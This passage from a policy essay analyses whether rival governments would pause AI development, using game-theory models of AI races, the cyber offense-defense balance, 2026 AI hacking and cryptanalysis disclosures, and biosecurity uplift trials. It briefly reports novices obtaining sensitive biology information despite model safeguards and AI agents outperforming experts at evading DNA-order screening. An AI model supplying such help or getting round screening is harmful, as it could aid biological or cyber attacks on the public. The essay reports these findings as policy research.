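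The RAND model has the same gap as Nicholson's memo. It assumes that one of the two countries will develop AGI, so neither can choose a world without it, and the cautious option is closer to pacing than to a pause. Abraham and colleagues also assume that the shared cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Under that assumption, a country whose rival has already accelerated does best by accelerating too, however large the cost. They note that the game would change if two racers created more danger than one. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends another RAND model to include dangers that accumulate on the way to AGI, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation.

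*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts from the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to have in mind and revises them in three steps. Higher payoffs are better, and only their order matters.

| Assumption added at each step | Races alone | Neither races | Both race | Holds back alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The view of those who favor racing** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
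| **A race brings more catastrophic risk** | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Still a prisoner's dilemma |
| **The winner may not dominate the loser** | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Racing no longer beats restraint if the rival holds back |
| **Cooperation and deterrence reduce the risks** | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Stag hunt |

Evidence that a race is dangerous is therefore not enough to make governments stop. In these tables, the dilemma ends only when a lone racer expects to gain less. The move to a stag hunt then depends on raising the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum justify this increase partly by the benefits of international cooperation, but they don't try to estimate how likely governments are to cooperate. The payoff for holding back alone stays at 0 throughout, so a government that is certain its rival will race should still race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are reluctant to draw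 that conclusion because a race could end in human extinction, which might be worse than a rival's victory, and because they think restraint by one side makes the other less likely to race.

An older model, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), adds the temptation to cut corners on safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winning system works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams also have a level of enmity e, from 0 if they don't care who wins to 1 if a rival's success seems as bad as a disaster.

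If no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself, and skill is spread evenly between 0 and μ, the teams settle on

s = μ / (e × n)

for n teams, or on complete safety if that fraction is 1 or more. With two bitter enemies and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 50%. With five, it is 80%. If two teams regard a rival's success as only half as bad as a disaster, the chance falls to zero.

If everyone's skill is public, the chance of disaster for the two bitter enemies rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close competitor takes more risks to stay ahead. Inspections that reveal a narrow lead could therefore make rivals race more recklessly, unless they have also agreed to limit the race. However, Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreement.

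Their model assumes that someone will finish the race and that only the winner's safety level affects the risk of disaster. The result shows how competition erodes caution. It can't show whether governments would accept a halt, because no team in the model can stop.

### Why a moderate advantage for attack can be the worst

In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe argue that states' welfare follows a U shape as attack gets easier, whereas the standard view is that it falls steadily. States do best when defense has a large advantage, worst when attack and defense are closer to even, and somewhat better again when attack has a large advantage.

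In their model, two identical states divide their resources between arms and everything else, and then decide whether to attack. War eliminates the loser. The winner takes the loser's territory and never needs to arm again. The balance is a number m, which says how many times larger a defender's forces must be than an attacker's to give each side an even chance. An attacker's chance of winning is

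m × (attacker's arms) / [m × (attacker's arms) + (defender's arms)]

When defense has a large advantage, m is small and a few weapons are enough to deter an attack. As m rises, each state has to spend more on arms to stay safe. Bressler and colleagues give the example of Nazi Germany, where military spending grew from 1% of national output in 1933 to 20% by 1938. Germany rearmed for conquest, but the cost also made it harder to stay at peace. In the model, once m is high enough, the states cannot afford enough arms to keep the peace, so they fight.

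Further increases in m make war less wasteful. If m is 1 and the two sides have equal forces, adding 10% to the attacker's arms raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 52.4%. If m is 9, the same addition raises it only from 90% to about 90.8%. When m is high, attacking first matters more than having a larger army, so states spend less on arms. Wars are also shorter because fewer end in stalemate. The long civil wars of sixteenth-century Japan ended when three successive leaders learned to take and hold large territories, and two and a half centuries of peace followed.

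This result doesn't mean that easier attack is desirable. The model adds together the welfare of both states, including the one that war eliminates, so a higher total wouldn't reassure a government that might be eliminated. The improvement also depends on states caring enough about the present to limit their arms spending. Bressler and colleagues also urge caution because leaders often expect a quick victory and get a long war. Their examples include Japan's invasion of Korea in 1592 and Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941.

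Bressler and colleagues compare each outcome with permanent peace and no arms, and call the difference the "costs of anarchy". These costs are highest when the offense-defense balance is in the middle of its range, so an enforceable agreement would be worth most there. If AI shifts the balance from strongly favoring defense toward even, rivals could have more reason to agree on limits, such as a pause, even though attack doesn't yet have the advantage.

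In their model, the attacker always strikes first and victory always ends the contest, so the U shape applies to attacks that can disarm or conquer. It disappears if war would do so much harm that even certain victory would be worse than peace, which they call the Pyrrhic victory condition. Nuclear weapons could create this condition if both sides had forces that would survive an attack. No state would then gain by attacking, however high m is. Two governments that could devastate but not disarm each other with AI would be in a similar position, so they would need a reason other than fear of conquest to limit AI.

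### Six premises for a mutual pause

The argument that offense dominance could lead rivals to a pause has six premises, and each of them is open to serious doubt.

1. AI progress increases the harm that each side can suffer faster than it improves either side's protection. But defenders use AI too, and they may gain the advantage once they can find and repair nearly all their weaknesses. A pause at the wrong moment could hold both sides at the point where attackers do best.

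2. Neither government expects to escape the danger by winning. Many supporters of racing expect exactly that. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay that disputes their reasoning, quotes one of them: "There's no mutually assured destruction. They win and you lose." Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose one's will on all rivals, may require being many steps ahead rather than one. A rival could also close the gap by stealing the leading model. A leader who believes in victory may still be willing to bet on it.

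3. Both leaderships believe this at the same time. Governments can look at the same facts and disagree. Between the world wars, Britain and France watched the same Germany, and France saw the greater threat. If only one government fears a race, the other can demand a high price for its cooperation. Jervis gives the example of Charles de Gaulle, who won concessions by threatening to break up the European Common Market because his partners valued it so much.

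4. A pause would stop the harm from growing. Existing systems would stay in use, however, and people would go on finding new ways to attack with them. Better algorithms and cheaper hardware would also let developers do more with the same resources, unless the agreement covered this research as well.

5. Each side would catch the other's cheating in time. Inspectors can count large data centers more easily than they can detect a better training method, and how early they must catch a violation depends on how quickly a cheater could pull ahead. Jervis adds that even perfect inspection can't guarantee that a rival will stay peaceful. He suggests dividing one large bargain into a series of small ones, so that neither side loses much if the other defects. That is easier with a gradual slowdown than with a single halt.

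6. The two governments can keep outsiders from overtaking them. Each year of a pause gives other states and open-weight developers time to catch up. Before the First World War, Winston Churchill worried about small countries that were buying warships, because their fleets could one day join a coalition against Britain. Such fleets would have mattered even more if the leading naval powers had stopped building.

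If all six premises hold, the two governments are in the assurance game of the worked example, or in an even better position. If a premise fails, the effect depends on which one. A government that expects to win outright will race even when it trusts its rival. If both governments want a pause but doubt they could catch cheating, they may race out of fear, and better inspection could change their minds. Inspecting each other won't help much if existing systems grow more dangerous anyway or a third country takes the lead.

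### Deterrence as a substitute for a pause

All six premises could be true and the governments might still keep building, because they might find it easier to deter each other than to stop. Mutual vulnerability gives each side a reason not to attack, but not necessarily a reason to stop developing weapons. In Jervis's account of nuclear deterrence, the United States spent less than 1% of its national output in 1978 on deterring a direct attack. Either superpower could protect its second-strike forces for much less than its rival spent trying to threaten them, so neither had to respond to every new missile on the other side. States in that position have much less need for an agreement.

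The worked example shows how effective deterrence would have to be. Suppose that the loss of 8 in a mutual race is 10 in expected harm minus 2 in benefits, such as new medicines and economic growth. If fear of retaliation prevents 90% of the harm, only 1 remains, and a mutual race is better than a mutual pause by 1. Both governments then prefer to keep developing AI. In this example, deterrence has to prevent more than 80% of the harm for that to happen.

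That standard is hard to meet if much of the harm would come from accidents, criminals or terrorists, since threats of retaliation do little to stop them. If these sources account for 3 of the 10, continued building would bring each government 3 in harm and 2 in benefits, even if deterrence between the two worked perfectly. A mutual pause would still be better, but by 1 instead of 8. The governments might not think so small a gain worth the trouble of inspecting each other.

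Deterrence also requires retaliatory forces that stay safe as the technology changes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that AI could make nuclear submarines and missiles easier to locate, and that even a mistaken belief that it can do this could be dangerous. If AI development threatens these forces, governments can't safely rely on deterrence while continuing that development. They would have a reason to limit at least the systems that could find and disarm them.

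The nuclear case offers some support for narrow limits of this kind. Jervis explains that once neither side can protect its cities, weapons that promise protection upset the balance. Washington and Moscow therefore agreed to restrict missile defenses, which helped keep each side vulnerable to the other without requiring either to give up its missiles. A comparable AI agreement might ban systems designed to track submarines but let both countries keep training more capable models.

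Governments may build more weapons than deterrence requires. Jervis notes that when safety depends on appearing willing to run terrible risks, a state may fear that ignoring a rival's buildup will look like weakness. It may then build weapons to impress its rival or reassure its allies. The same fear could make a leader reluctant to propose an AI pause, even if the country's ability to retaliate were secure.

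Better protection is another alternative to a halt. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and learn to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race or slow it down. A government can begin this without its rival's consent, a large practical advantage over a pause. There is still a case for a limit if attack keeps improving faster than protection, but a government can work on protection while it waits to find out whether that happens.

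Mutual vulnerability is therefore most likely to produce a pause, rather than deterrence, when continued development is itself the danger. That would be the case if more capable systems made catastrophic accidents more likely, gave small groups access to weapons of mass destruction, or threatened both sides' ability to retaliate. If the main danger is a deliberate attack by a rival government, and both sides can reliably strike back, they have good reason to avoid war but much less reason to stop developing AI.

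## Cyber attack and cyber defense

Hacking by states and hacking by criminals call for different responses. The threat of retaliation may deter a rival state from breaking into a power grid to prepare for war, but it does little to stop a criminal gang from using much the same tools to lock a hospital's files for ransom.

AI is likely to affect hacking earlier than most other fields. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, points out that hacking is entirely digital, so AI systems can learn from simulated battles without a laboratory or a proving ground. Withers (2025), in *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, adds that a computer can often check whether an attempt to exploit a flaw has worked. This gives AI models a clear training signal.

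### From finding a flaw to repairing it

An intruder first needs a weakness, such as a flaw in a program or a password that an employee left in public code. AI can search for both much faster than people can, for attackers and defenders alike. To use a software flaw, the attacker also needs an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to gain control of a system. Writing an exploit used to take scarce expertise. A defender can repair a flaw without writing an exploit for it.

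Once inside, the attacker has to map the network, gain wider permissions and move from machine to machine undetected. Lohn notes that AI can speed up skilled work, such as figuring out how an unfamiliar program operates, but hardly speeds up copying or encrypting files, which computers already do quickly. Capable models need a lot of computing power, so an intruder must either run a weak model on the victim's machines or exchange data with a strong one elsewhere, and either could reveal the intrusion. Defenders, by contrast, can run the best model they can afford on their own hardware and let it monitor their whole network.

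Automation has helped defenders detect intruders for decades. According to Withers, by 2018 up to 94% of discovered malware could change its own code to avoid recognition, and defenders increasingly used machine learning to catch it. Large companies have staff who investigate alerts around the clock. AI could do similar work for smaller organizations, though attackers may learn to mislead it.

Developers can often write a patch, or repair, quickly, but their customers may take much longer to install it. An update may require a restart, and a faulty update can do as much damage as an attack, as when one from the security company CrowdStrike grounded airlines in 2024. Lohn therefore expects AI to help defenders more by testing whether updates are safe to install than by writing them faster. Some flaws in computer hardware have no easy repair.

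### Which arguments grow stronger as AI improves

Scholars have argued for decades about whether attack or defense has the advantage in cyberspace. Lohn collected nine arguments for each side and asked how advances in AI would affect them, without trying to decide which side is ahead. The table sorts the arguments roughly by expected effect.

| Effect of better AI | Arguments that defense has the advantage | Arguments that attack has the advantage |
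|---|---|---|
| **Probably stronger** | Defenders design the systems that attackers must enter. They can watch their own networks. They can use as much computing power as they can afford. | Attackers need only one success. They choose their goals. Defenders have more bureaucracy. |
| **Probably weaker** | Attacks take a long time to prepare. | Targets are easy to find, while attackers hide. Attackers choose when to strike. |
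| **Could go either way** | Defenders can limit the damage and recover. Attackers must get through several defenses. Defenders outnumber attackers. Attackers risk escalation. | Attackers choose whom to strike. Defenders must keep their systems running. Many programs repeat the same mistakes. Many systems depend on one component. |
| **Little change** | Most attacks are illegal or illegitimate. | |

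Attackers need only one success, and this advantage grows when AI makes it easier to launch many attempts. Suppose an intruder must get past five independent defenses, each of which stops half of all attempts. One attempt succeeds about 3% of the time, but a hundred attempts have a 96% chance of at least one success. Seven more such defenses would reduce that chance to about 2%. Extra defenses can therefore offset a large increase in attempts, as long as they are independent. If all twelve rely on the same AI model, a trick that works against the model may get past every one.

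A defender with better AI than its attacker can still be breached. Lohn imagines a defender who closes off a million possible methods of attack and a weaker attacker who knows only a thousand. If even one of the thousand is not among the million, the attacker can get in. A lead in AI therefore fully protects a country only if its models find every method of attack that weaker models find.

Withers accepts that AI has so far helped defenders on balance but identifies three trends that could reverse this. One is the rising cost of running the most capable models. In a hypothetical case where a thorough search for weaknesses costs $10,000 per system, a company with 10,000 systems needs $100 million to check them all, while an attacker can check ten promising ones for $100,000. This example overstates the problem for widely used software, because the developer can search it once and send the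 fix to every customer. The cost is harder to share when the weakness is in how a company has set up its own network.

The other trends are that attacks are being automated from start to finish and that AI systems remain unreliable. Unreliability hurts defenders more. An attacker whose AI makes a mistake can usually try again, but a mistake by a defender's AI can shut down the business it is meant to protect. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports a similar argument that Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), made in September 2026. An attacker's AI gets a clear signal when an exploit works, while defensive work often has no clear measure of success. Chismon concluded that a person still has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it, so defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers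 can.

### What happened in 2026

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic kept a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of its hacking skills. Anthropic had used it to find thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company's previous public model, Opus 4.6, had found about 500 in open-source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Mythos Preview could also write exploits for the flaws it found. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that it scored 83.1% on CyberGym, a test of how well AI agents exploit real software flaws, against 66.6% for Opus 4.6. The score rose less than the number of discoveries, but a fixed test doesn't count flaws that nobody knew about.

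When Anthropic published its results, more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. Anyone else who found them before they were fixed could have exploited them. The company gave defenders access to the model first, but that only helps if they can fix the flaws before attackers get comparable models.

Software repairs sped up. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that by November major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

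Three weeks later the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers used none of the newly discovered flaws. They combined security-testing software with cheap open models, or with commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. The AI agents searched exhaustively and cheaply for familiar weaknesses, such as forgotten keys and unprotected connections between programs. They were easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that later versions might be stealthier. It judged that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

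The two announcements are consistent if AI had made old weaknesses easier to exploit before attackers began to exploit new ones at scale. AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that reached real systems during security tests that summer also got in mostly by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords.

A rise in successful attacks doesn't by itself prove that offense is dominant. If ordinary precautions would have stopped nearly all of them, defense is still affordable, and the harm comes from organizations not paying for it. The NCSC blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organizations exposed, and NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. However, the rise the NCSC observed mostly reflects intrusions that victims noticed, and would not include those by a foreign intelligence service that hid well. It is therefore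 better evidence about criminals than about the balance between great powers.

The short-run danger is that attackers can adopt a new tool in days, while a water company may need years to replace old equipment. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

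### Proving that software is correct

Over a longer period, defenders could gain the advantage by finding and repairing nearly all the flaws, as the flaw-finding model described earlier suggests. They could also use formal verification to write software with fewer flaws. A programmer writes down a property that a program should have, such as never reading another program's memory. A mathematical proof then shows that the property holds for every input the proof covers, not only the inputs that somebody thought to test, and a simple, trusted program checks each step of the proof.

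The obstacle to provably secure software has always been the labor it takes. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took experts about 20 person-years. AI could take over much of this work. Lohn thinks large numbers of AI software designers as good as human experts might be enough to significantly advance provably secure design, though this might require AI that surpasses the experts.

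A formal proof about software shows only that it has a specified property under assumed conditions. It can't stop an employee from giving away a password. Lohn adds that proofs depend on assumptions such as reliable hardware, but that defenders then have a smaller job because they can concentrate on protecting those assumptions. Most of the attacks the NCSC described relied on forgotten keys and careless settings, so verified software would have stopped few of them. Verified software would help more against a government that searches for unknown flaws in well-defended systems.

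AI may also increase the amount of code that needs protection by helping developers write more of it. Lohn expects the balance to depend on how far AI advances. If AI makes unknown flaws plentiful, attackers probably gain more than defenders. Still more capable systems could make provably secure software common and shift the advantage back to defenders. Even then, old equipment would remain vulnerable until its owners replaced it.

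| | Short run | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| **Criminals** | Cheap tools let them attack many neglected systems. | They may have fewer easy targets if AI gives small organizations competent security. |
| **Rival great powers** | They can exploit unknown flaws before anyone repairs them. | Verified software leaves them fewer flaws, but they can still target people, suppliers and hardware. |

### Weaknesses in encryption

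Encryption is the clearest historical case of technology favoring defense, and AI has begun to test it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two new attacks that Mythos Preview helped find. One seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other worked against a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in operation.

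On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced a more serious discovery. While testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government and restricted access to the findings, and they did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public.

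Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's NCSC, had already confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it and described it as "the domain of national security".

A weakness in an algorithm's mathematics is harder to fix than a flaw in one program, because everyone who uses the algorithm has to switch to another. Replacements already exist in post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematical problems. Anthropic and OpenAI say the new American standards do not share these weaknesses, and both companies brought forward their own switch by several years, to the first half of 2027. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British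 internet traffic, though Britain's deadline for moving the highest-priority systems is the end of 2030. The US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that it also told them to remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some in wide use.

In July, before the December findings, the cryptographer Matthew Green argued that there "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at breaking codes (quoted in Willison, 2026). Governments and companies were already choosing new cryptographic methods, and AI could expose the bad ones before the world depended on them. Withdrawing a weak candidate helps defense. The December findings are more mixed because they concern methods that people already use. New encryption also can't protect messages that an intelligence agency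 copied years ago and stored to read later.

This episode shows why a lead in AI is valuable to a government and why it may not last. If only one state knew of such a weakness, it might secretly read its rivals' messages. But two companies found weaknesses independently within months, so other laboratories may be able to find them too.

### Tools that governments cannot easily show, count or hand over

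States keep their best cyber tools secret because a rival that sees an exploit can repair the flaw it uses, whereas a missile still works after being paraded. Each state therefore has to guess what the others have. Leaders may overestimate a rival's ability to attack, or dismiss a real threat because they have seen no proof of it.

Cyber weapons can be stored as files on a laptop, so satellites cannot photograph them the way they photograph missile bases. Even if inspectors had access to the weapons, counting them would not help much, because a thousand exploits for obsolete software may be less useful than one for a program that every ministry uses. That one exploit can also become useless overnight when the program's developer issues an update. A state that hands over its cyber weapons under an agreement can keep copies or use the same AI model to make new ones.

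A government that expects its rival to repair a software flaw soon has a reason to strike first, while its exploit still works. This is dangerous in a crisis. According to Lohn, AI could increase this pressure by helping defenders find flaws faster, or reduce it by helping attackers replace lost exploits so quickly that losing one hardly matters.

Espionage is even harder to tell apart from attack. A spy and a saboteur both need to break in, gain wide permissions and stay hidden. Their actions may differ only at the last step, when the spy copies data and the saboteur destroys it or shuts down something such as a power station. Governments generally accept that states spy on one another, but they can't be sure that an intruder who has only spied so far won't attack later. Withers cites an American intelligence assessment that Chinese state-sponsored hackers have been gaining positions in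 US critical infrastructure to prepare for disruptive or destructive attacks in a major crisis.

Faster AI attacks could make such preparations less necessary, because a state could wait until it needed access. Investigators who captured an AI agent might also be able to test in isolation whether it would destroy anything. But Lohn warns that an attacker could usually update a harmless agent to make it destructive, so the test would show only what the agent was built to do when it was captured.

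Some defensive measures reveal much more about a state's intentions than searching for software flaws does. Rewriting a program in a safer language, requiring a second proof of identity and switching to stronger encryption don't give a state a way into anyone else's network, so a government can invest in them without looking like an attacker. However, a state with very strong defenses would also have less to fear from retaliation.

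### Does cyber attack decide wars?

The strongest evidence that cyber attacks are not decisive in war comes from Ukraine. Withers finds that they played a relatively modest role in Russia's full invasion in 2022, even though Russia had experienced hackers and Ukraine was digitally advanced. Many experts had expected a sweeping cyber offensive. Russian cyberattacks on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016 had left hundreds of thousands of people without electricity. In 2017 Russia's NotPetya malware, which looked like ransomware but offered no way to recover the files, spread far beyond Ukraine and caused more than $10 billion in damage worldwide.

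Sophisticated cyber attacks take months of planning and thousands of hours of labor, which makes them hard to coordinate with an army's movements. Victims can often restore damaged systems from backups, whereas a destroyed bridge has to be rebuilt. Defenders also keep some of their most dangerous systems off the internet or limit what those systems can do. Cyber attacks also cannot replace the soldiers a state needs to hold territory.

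Withers replies that AI could remove the time limit by automating the whole attack. A commander might then request a cyberattack days rather than months before an operation. Lohn adds that AI could let a state launch enough attempts to be confident that at least one would work, even if nobody could predict which. The historical record may also be misleading, because the most capable states have mostly held back from high-impact attacks on one another.

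Automation speeds up a cyber campaign only where human labor is the bottleneck. Suppose an attack takes 100 days, of which 90 are work that AI can do ten times faster and 10 are spent waiting for political approval and for a chance to enter the target. The attack would still take 19 days. That could be fast enough to support a planned invasion, but not to respond to a missile strike. AI may therefore make cyber attacks more useful in war without making them decisive.

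Cyberattacks can seriously harm a government even if they never decide a battle or a war. If attacks become cheap enough, hospitals and banks may have to give up useful online services because they can't protect them. States also gain a lot from stealing plans and technology in peacetime, and the victims may never find out. Both the harm and the gains bear on whether governments will accept limits on AI.

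### Limits on access, and reasons to keep going

Rival governments share an interest in keeping the most dangerous AI capabilities away from criminals, because criminals threaten companies and public services in every advanced economy. Martin notes that the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the United States and Britain, and the Chinese Communist Party's top intelligence official have both voiced concern about advanced AI's effects on cyber conflict. Lohn thinks even rival countries with competing AI systems might agree to keep those systems from terrorists and some criminals.

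A government can accept limits on access more easily than a pause because its own agencies can keep using and improving the models. Companies have begun to impose such limits. In September, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that it would initially limit the model's most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports. These limits can't recall open models already released or stop a determined reseller, and the attackers the NCSC described relied on both open models and resellers.

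Crime also doesn't hurt all governments equally. Some shelter criminal gangs that attack foreigners, and Lohn notes that certain Russian groups call off an attack if the target has a Russian keyboard layout installed. A state that benefits from this has less reason to help its neighbors.

Competition between great powers, by contrast, makes governments less willing to pause. A government with better AI can find flaws in its rivals' systems, read their secrets and repair its own weaknesses. If a rival never discovers the intrusion, it can't retaliate. Under the payoffs described earlier, racing alone then brings a larger gain with little extra harm, which moves the two governments toward a prisoner's dilemma. The leading government has to keep renewing its lead as rivals patch their systems and improve their own models, which gives it more reason to continue than to stop.

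Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. The argument is strong against unilateral restraint, since a country that stopped searching would leave flaws in its own systems for others to find. It is weaker against a mutual limit, because the adversaries would have to stop as well. However, neither government could easily tell whether the other had stopped, because a search for flaws can take place inside an ordinary data center and its results may stay secret until an attack.

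Even if both sides kept to a pause, existing models would stay in use. Criminals could keep attacking neglected systems, and defenders would not get more capable models to help them catch up. Cyber conflict therefore makes governments more willing to restrict who can use advanced AI than to stop developing it. That could change if new models kept making attacks easier before either side could repair its systems, and if much of the damage came from groups that neither government could deter.

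## Biological attack and biological defense

A small group that no government can deter could do enormous damage with a biological weapon. If a few people used AI to help start a pandemic, it could reach every country, including the one whose companies built the AI. Rival governments therefore share an interest in preventing such a pandemic. Whether that interest would lead them to pause depends on how much AI helps attackers and whether narrower measures would be enough.

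### Why most analysts think biology favors attack

A contagious pathogen spreads without further effort from the attacker. The defender has to notice the outbreak, develop a vaccine or drug, manufacture it and deliver it to millions of people, while also paying for tests, protective equipment and hospital care. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* summarizes a list of such imbalances by a team at RAND, who concluded that attack has a distinct advantage. The only item on the list that favored defense was that governments, universities and drug companies have more money and better equipment than attackers, who must work in secret.

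If cases double every four days, 100 cases become more than 3 million in 60 days. A government that notices the outbreak 20 days earlier faces 1/32 as many cases, so early detection is very valuable.

Defenders can also use this arithmetic, because an outbreak shrinks once each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. If each person infects three others, a measure that halves transmission leaves 1.5, and the outbreak keeps growing. Two such measures that work independently leave 0.75, and the outbreak dies out. Partial defenses may therefore seem to achieve little until together they bring the number below one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) mentions several defenses that don't depend on knowing the pathogen in advance, such as reducing indoor transmission and developing antivirals that work against many viruses. These take years to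 put in place, whereas a software company can send a fix to every customer in a day.

### What holds attackers back

A biological attacker must get materials and equipment, carry out complex procedures, and find out whether the result works. Each step takes skill and creates a chance of getting caught. Even after a successful release, the outbreak may die out early or spread to people the attacker wanted to spare. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone. The cult later killed people with nerve gas.

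Scholars disagree about how much the need for skill protects against biological attack. Much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain only through practice. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), of the American biosecurity organization SecureBio, warn in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* against relying on this protection, because the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills.

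Automation could also reduce the need for skill. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have built AutoDNA, a laboratory where AI agents turn written requests into experiments. But Turner (2026) notes in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people set up the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with equipment failures. The demonstrations also involved no cells or animals.

Some specialists think the discussion gives too much weight to extreme cases. Arnold and Mauroni (2026), in *Possible Is Not Plausible*, argue that nightmare scenarios have taken over policy on unconventional weapons. The many obstacles do make any one attacker unlikely to succeed, but that is less reassuring if AI greatly increases the number of people who could try.

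### Does AI help novices?

The largest laboratory trial so far found that large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, gave novices little benefit. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models of mid-2025 without the usual filters against dangerous requests. For eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on tasks that modeled virus production, using a harmless virus.

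Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, and people with AI generally got further before failing. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

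The trial can't rule out a substantial effect, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

Bad advice from the AI models may explain part of the result. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In one task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that most lacked the manual skill. But only 29 had used a plan that could have worked, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41% instead of 21%. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the planning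 mistakes, and they expect future trials could show a larger benefit.

AI already helps people a great deal with biology work they can do at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that experts had taken. The models often scored higher alone than with a novice using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

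Trials of planning fall between these two kinds of study. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) compares earlier trials, including one by Anthropic in which participants scored 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without AI, and 1.70 times as high with the smaller Sonnet 4. An earlier Anthropic trial with 30 experts had found no significant effect. *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), by the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American policy panel, cites such trials as evidence that people with modest scientific training make significantly stronger weapons plans with a leading model. A better plan is still far from a working weapon, and participants in these trials did not have to carry out their plans.

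### Help for experts, and what the laboratories report

Trained scientists may gain more from AI than novices, because they can recognize a wrong answer and ask a better question. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that AI agents have outperformed the median human expert on computer tasks that included designing DNA fragments and evading the screening of DNA orders. It also suggests that AI could help experts in neighboring fields fill gaps in their knowledge.

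In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases of worrying biological research with its Claude models. According to *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026), the users hid their countries while asking for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. They were scientists, as *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) points out, so a study of novices is weak evidence of how much help they might have received. The requests alone don't prove that anyone was building a weapon, since research on dangerous pathogens can also serve medicine.

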